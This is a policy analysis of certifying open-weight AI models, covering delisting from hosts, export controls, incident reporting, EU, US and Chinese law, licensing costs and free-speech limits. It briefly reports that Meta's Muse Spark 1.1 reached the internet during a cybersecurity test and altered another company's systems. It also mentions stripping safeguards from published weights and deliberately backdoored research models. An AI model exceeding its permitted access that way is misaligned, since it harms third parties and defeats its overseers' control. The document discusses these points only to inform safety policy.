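| Hosts | Remove files and accounts, and block known hashes | Slightly altered copies and other hosts |
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run a model, and cut off abusive customers | People with their own hardware |
| App stores | Reject apps that use a revoked model | Websites and programs that people install directly |
| Buyers | Allow only certified files on their own systems | Everybody else |
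| Courts | Order a known person or company to stop, and award damages | Anonymous uploaders and many defendants abroad |

The services that make models easy to run may matter more than the hosts that store the most files. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, which lets people run a model with one command, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications used one family of models, mainly because Ollama's catalogue included it by default. Removing a model from such a catalogue could therefore affect many applications.

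Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, also favours relying on the companies that provide access to models. This approach is much less useful against someone who already has a copy of a model and a graphics card good enough to run it.

Hawkins and colleagues explain that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a procedure for acting on notices about illegal content. Britain's Online Safety Act banned sharing deepfakes, but critics pointed out that it didn't ban making them. A court can fine a host or order it to act, but someone must first find the model and show that it is illegal.

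US courts may also be reluctant to ban the publication of weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US constitution protects, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech safeguards whether or not they do. Suing over a breached licence may not work either, because it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights.

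### Export controls before and after publication

Governments use export controls to restrict what companies may provide to foreigners. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints".

Developers can withdraw a closed model after release because they control where it runs. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

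The order took effect quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, it could not have cut off access. Similarly, a government can block the release of a model's weights, but once they are published it can only restrict what people need to run them, such as chips and cloud services. Those restrictions might slow down someone who wants to run a very large model, but they would not affect someone running a compressed 27-billion-weight model on a home graphics card.

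Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the order. An article in Lawfare called this "the market's reply", but Z.ai must have started work on the model well before the order, since training one that size takes far longer than a day. GLM-5.2 also wasn't a full substitute, since CAISI found that its cyber skills only roughly matched those of an older Claude model. The timing shows that customers had an alternative, but not how many switched to it.

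Earlier US policy avoided the problem because the Biden administration's export controls on weights applied only to closed models, according to an article in Just Security. The article argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and that developers should decide how to release each model based on its risk. They would then make that decision before publication, when a tamper test can still affect how the model is released.

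### Does delisting reduce use?

Removing a model from a host could reduce its use or merely send people to another site. So far there is evidence for both, but none of these studies measured total use before and after a removal.

After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found roughly 5,000 such models on Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, mostly on Civitai. The two counts used different methods, and other models may have gone to smaller sites or private groups, so the comparison is only a rough sign that most of the models did not move to Hugging Face.

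Convenience seems to affect how much developers use uncensored models. New applications using these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs notes that this growth began before the surge in new uncensored models and coincided with improvements to Ollama. If developers mostly use what is easy to install, making a model harder to install should put some of them off, though people who badly want a particular model will probably still find it.

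A repository could measure the effect of removing a model by counting downloads across several hosts. Suppose a model has 10,000 downloads a month before its main host removes it, and copies on other hosts then gain 4,000 downloads a month. If downloads of similar models that nobody removed fell by 10% over the same period, the model would probably have had about 9,000 a month without the removal. The removal therefore moved about 4,000 monthly downloads to other hosts and prevented about 5,000. This estimate leaves out private sharing and copies people already had.

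Preventing half of the downloads of a model that makes sexual images of real people would be well worth the effort, because each user may have different victims. Halving downloads would achieve much less for a model that can help design a pathogen, since a single determined user might cause a disaster.

### Incident reports and private use

A certifier would learn about faults sooner if users had to report them. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

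OpenAI told the public and the European regulators about its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

The first duty does not cover most open-weight models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as were used to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Someone who fine-tunes a larger model rarely uses enough computing power to become its provider, so they usually have no duty to report either.

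Even a provider with a duty to report can only report what it knows. Suppose a clinic runs a fine-tuned model on its own computer and the model suggests the wrong dose. If a nurse notices and corrects it, nobody outside the clinic is likely to hear about the mistake. If nobody notices and a patient becomes ill, the staff may blame human error. The base model's developer has no access to the clinic's records and may not know that the derivative exists. If users recognise 30% of serious faults, trace a fifth of those to the model and report a quarter of the ones they trace, the certifier will hear about 1.5% of them. (These rates are invented, but a few ordinary obstacles are enough to hide nearly everything.)

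A certifier therefore shouldn't treat a year without reports as evidence that a model is safe. It can get better information by requiring organisations that want a certificate for a complete system to keep logs and report faults in confidence. A hospital supplier might well accept that condition. Hobbyists who don't need a certificate wouldn't have to report anything, and people who use a model to commit crimes won't report their use of it.

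## Making certification voluntary, rewarded or compulsory

A hospital supplier will keep logs and report faults in return for a certificate only if the certificate is worth having. Customers can make it valuable by asking for it. A government can go further by buying only certified models, giving certified developers some protection in court, or forbidding anyone to publish an uncertified model.

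### Four legal roles for a certificate

| Role | Who would seek a certificate | Who would avoid it | Models published abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary label | Firms whose customers ask, and some developers with something to hide | Volunteers who can't pay, and famous developers who don't need it | Foreign developers may apply but lose little if they don't |
| Condition of public purchasing | Companies that sell to governments | Developers with no public customers | Suppliers who build on them must get them certified |
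| Defence in court | Companies with enough money to be worth suing | Anonymous uploaders | Useful mainly to local firms that use the model |
| Licence before release | Every developer the law can reach | Anyone willing to publish anonymously or from another country | Still available to download |

A voluntary label is the easiest to introduce, but it may attract few applicants. Fairly Trained's list had only 13 entries after almost two years. A voluntary label may also attract less trustworthy applicants, as TRUSTe's did.

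A purchasing rule binds the buyer, so it works even if the developer is in another country. Suppose a government requires a certificate for a $2 million translation contract. A supplier with a 10% profit margin and a one in four chance of winning expects to gain $50,000 by bidding. It would pay for a $5,000 test but not for a $150,000 tamper test, so the government would have to fund the expensive tests or let suppliers share them.

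The rule also needs a testable standard and a published test, because otherwise a supplier can't know whether its model qualifies. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the US government to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The law firm Skadden (2025) found it unclear how officials would judge this, and advised companies to consider how they might prove that their systems meet the requirement.

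A defence in court is more valuable to large companies, but injured people pay for it. If a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm for which its developer would be liable, a complete defence saves the developer $200,000 a year on average and costs the victims the same amount. California's SB 813 originally included a strong defence, but legislators removed it. A fairer defence would cover only the certified file and the kind of harm the laboratory tested for, and a developer would lose it by hiding information from the certifier.

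Volunteers would gain less from such a defence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, already excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a volunteer's model into a product can still be liable, so it has more reason to want the certificate.

Only a licence can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it is also the most expensive option to enforce and the easiest to challenge in court.

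### What EU law exempts

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a certificate before a developer publishes a general-purpose model. Developers carry out their duties themselves, supervised by the Commission's AI Office, and the Act exempts free and open-source models from some of those duties.

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models that developers charge for and models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use. An open-weight model that anyone can download may therefore not qualify.

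| Duty of the model's provider | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
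| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Doesn't apply | Required |

A developer would have to train a 27-billion-weight model on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. In 2025, Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. A model small enough to run at home can therefore be very capable and still keep the exemption, although the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing a model's safeguards also takes far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold.

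The rules apply to foreign developers who place models on the EU market. But a foreign developer whose model qualifies for the exemption does not need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody there to contact when something goes wrong.

The Act also exempts complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans, or are subject to transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. An open-source program that ranks job applicants must therefore meet the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

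As of December 2026, a developer can lawfully publish most open-weight models in the EU without independent testing. A voluntary certificate could still help a company that builds a high-risk system on one of these models, because the company will need evidence about a model it didn't make.

### US policy since 2024

In 2024, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about capable open models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if necessary. The NTIA also wanted audits of certain closed models, because open models will probably be able to do the same things later. These audits would give the government only a few months' warning.

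The 2025 AI Action Plan then expressed a strong preference for open models as a way to promote innovation and establish American standards abroad.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI, which led to a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the review would leave out open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before release, but officials have not clearly defined which models are covered. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.

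The White House hasn't explained the exemption. Tech Brew suggests that officials may see little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove after downloading the model. This is a good reason to use a tamper test instead of an ordinary safety test, but not to exempt the models.

In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Country of origin is a crude measure of safety, and buyers would learn more from seeing how both countries' models perform on the same tests.

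Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would go much further. It would require developers to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should test the models.

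### Does the White House accord cover open releases?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

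- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

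The deadlines followed on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the board committees will only "aim" to meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

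The published accounts of the accord mention neither an exemption nor a rule for open releases. If Meta publishes the weights of a frontier model, the commitments should apply while Meta trains and runs the model. They can't apply to other people's copies, which Meta has no way to monitor. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, so a good report would not be a certificate for a particular file or permission to publish it.

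The accord also lacks signatures from most of the companies that publish the leading open models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon, which makes the best American open model.

### China's controls on public services

China regulates services built with AI models more strictly than the publication of model weights. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't create a separate licence for publishing weights.

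TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. A company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for each test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

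A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass China's registration tests, which is far too many failures for the rarest and most serious harms. The tests also cover political content that other countries would not want a model to suppress. A foreign buyer therefore can't treat registration as evidence that a model is safe.

TC260-003 also told companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that its developer had registered. This resembles a government purchasing rule, except that it binds companies that offer services to the public. A developer can publish an unregistered model but loses customers in China who need a registered one. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

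Chinese developers who publish on Hugging Face can therefore reach foreign users without an outside test for biological or cyber dangers. Some legal scholars in China want to keep the rules light. Their 2024 draft of a model law on AI, which has no legal force, would reduce liability for people who share open-source AI for free and explain its risks.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

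Governments can also reward certified releases with benefits other than protection from injury claims. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed that the US government give the leading laboratories the antitrust safe harbour they want, which would let them cooperate on security without the risk of being sued as a cartel. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

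The think tank's reasoning is mainly commercial. American companies publish open models irregularly, so developers who need to plan ahead choose Qwen or DeepSeek. Many hosts can compete to run a published model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would give developers an alternative. Evaluation would also come before release, when it can still prevent harm.

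*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) backs a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If the companies don't need the exemption for security, the public would be giving them market power in return for the models.

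The evaluation also gives a laboratory that would rather not publish a reason to submit a model that is likely to fail, since it could then keep the safe harbour and release nothing. Laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear that rivals will train smaller models to imitate them. To prevent this, the law could suspend the safe harbour if a laboratory missed two scheduled releases in a row, whatever the reason, but that would put pressure on evaluators to pass a dangerous model. A better rule might let the laboratory submit an older or smaller model instead, since either would probably be easier to release safely.

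Offering American antitrust protection in return for certification would not attract Chinese companies or hobbyists, who have no use for that protection. The offer could increase the number of tested models but would not reduce the number of untested ones.

### Why supporters want compulsion

Publishing weights is irreversible. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that opposes a ban on open models, concedes that released weights are out of the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. A compulsory test before release might delay a useful model by a month, but releasing a model untested could have permanent consequences.

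Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the developers who most need testing. Someone who intends to publish a dangerous model will not apply for a certificate. A careful company may stop testing if its rivals save money and time by skipping the tests.

An article in Tech Policy Press shows why exempting open models looks odd. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The article argues that this should not let Meta avoid rigorous testing of the newer model. The argument is persuasive because Meta will have less control over that model after release.

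Supporters and opponents disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. Nvidia's letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams with access can find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the company has ever sought a ban, but disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*).

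Each side is probably right about some dangers. In software, attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, and defenders can sometimes fix them first. But GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that attackers can succeed even when a fix exists. In biology, defenders may need years to develop a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker makes in months. The case for compulsory certification is therefore much stronger for biological dangers than for most others.

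### What compulsion would cost

Requiring a licence for every model would be expensive. If each of the roughly 2,500 models uploaded to Hugging Face every day needed only the $66 automated test, the tests would cost about $60 million a year. A $2,000 human review of each model would add another $1.8 billion a year. Large companies could afford these fees, but most volunteers would presumably stop publishing.

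The licence could therefore strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Openness alone doesn't fix this. The NTIA warned in 2024 that published weights might create only a "perception of more competition" while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. But without open models, customers would lose one of the few alternatives they have now.

The loss would be greater in countries with few chips. Gomes cites a study that found only 30 countries had public cloud regions with graphics processors. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most governments can't train a frontier model, so their practical choices are to rent one from a foreign company or adapt one with published weights. A licensing authority in Washington or Brussels could remove the second option without answering to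 those countries' voters.

Under a licensing law, researchers would also lose some of their tools. For example, all the models in AuditBench ought to fail a safety test, because Anthropic deliberately gave them hidden behaviours. Studies of tampering require researchers to make and share harmful versions of models. The law would need an exemption for such research, perhaps with access limited to registered researchers, and someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

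Users might also move to foreign models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged US lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve that access. The group argued that every sector of industry benefits, including through lower AI costs. Its members have a commercial interest in cheap models, but so do the hospitals and town councils that buy their software. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open-source AI is ceding ground to China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

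In the most developed version of this argument, Gomes argues that if a government restricts open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled hardware, foreign providers and unsupervised tools, and regulators will see less than before. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

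This evidence is indirect. Chip smuggling shows that people evade controls on hardware, and the survey shows that employees ignore office rules, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts the publication of weights. People would plausibly evade those restrictions too, since weights are much easier to copy than chips, but the extent is unknown.

Gomes would rather build controls into the hardware. A chip could prove what it was running or limit large workloads that lacked such proof, and an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. A serious problem is that millions of existing graphics cards lack these controls and can already run compressed models. Gomes acknowledges that the monitoring could also threaten civil liberties.

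### The free-speech argument in the United States

A software developer has already won a similar case. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. An article in Lawfare recounts that a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, so the export rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the appeal court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

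A court may treat weights differently from source code, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read weights that way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on open releases as an administrative prior restraint, so a developer would have a serious argument against them.

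The free-speech safeguards that Vagle recommends might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. The Court held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and bear the burden of proof there. Under the reported Senate draft, the government could block a model and leave the developer to sue, which may not meet those requirements if weights count as speech.

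Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and they describe California as an early test case. A compulsory certificate could also face this challenge if it required developers to describe their training data. A voluntary scheme can ask for the same information with much less legal risk, because a developer who objects can decline to apply.

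### Where compulsion could be worth its cost

The costs and benefits differ so much between models that one rule for all of them would be a mistake. Suppose publishing a frontier base model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm that would not otherwise happen, and a test would catch half of such dangerous releases. The test is worth

0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $50 million,

compared with about $1.2 million for the computing and data in the larger of the two sample tamper tests earlier. For a hobbyist's fine-tune with a one in a billion chance of causing the same harm, the test is worth $50. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but the gap is large enough to survive big errors.

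The calculation counts only the harm that a release adds. When Amazon introduced Ergo, Moonshot's higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for about four weeks. If the US government had blocked Ergo, it would have kept little general capability from attackers. Unless China adopts a similar rule, an American licence can prevent a serious danger only when an American model is ahead of every foreign open model in some dangerous ability. That could easily happen, since American companies have the strongest closed models and could publish one.

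A narrow law could require an independent tamper test before anyone first publishes the weights of a base model near the frontier. Abilities measured in a short initial test would be a better trigger than training compute alone, because small models keep improving. The government would have perhaps 30 days to decide and would have to go to court to block a release. Fine-tuned models would need a licence only if their makers had added dangerous knowledge, for instance by training on unpublished virology data. Certification would stay voluntary for other derivatives.

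For foreign models, the government could require its own agencies, and perhaps operators of critical infrastructure, to use only tested files. Because the weights are public, it could also pay for the tests when the developer doesn't apply. Criminals could still download untested models, but a hospital in Ohio could find out whether the Chinese model in its software had passed.
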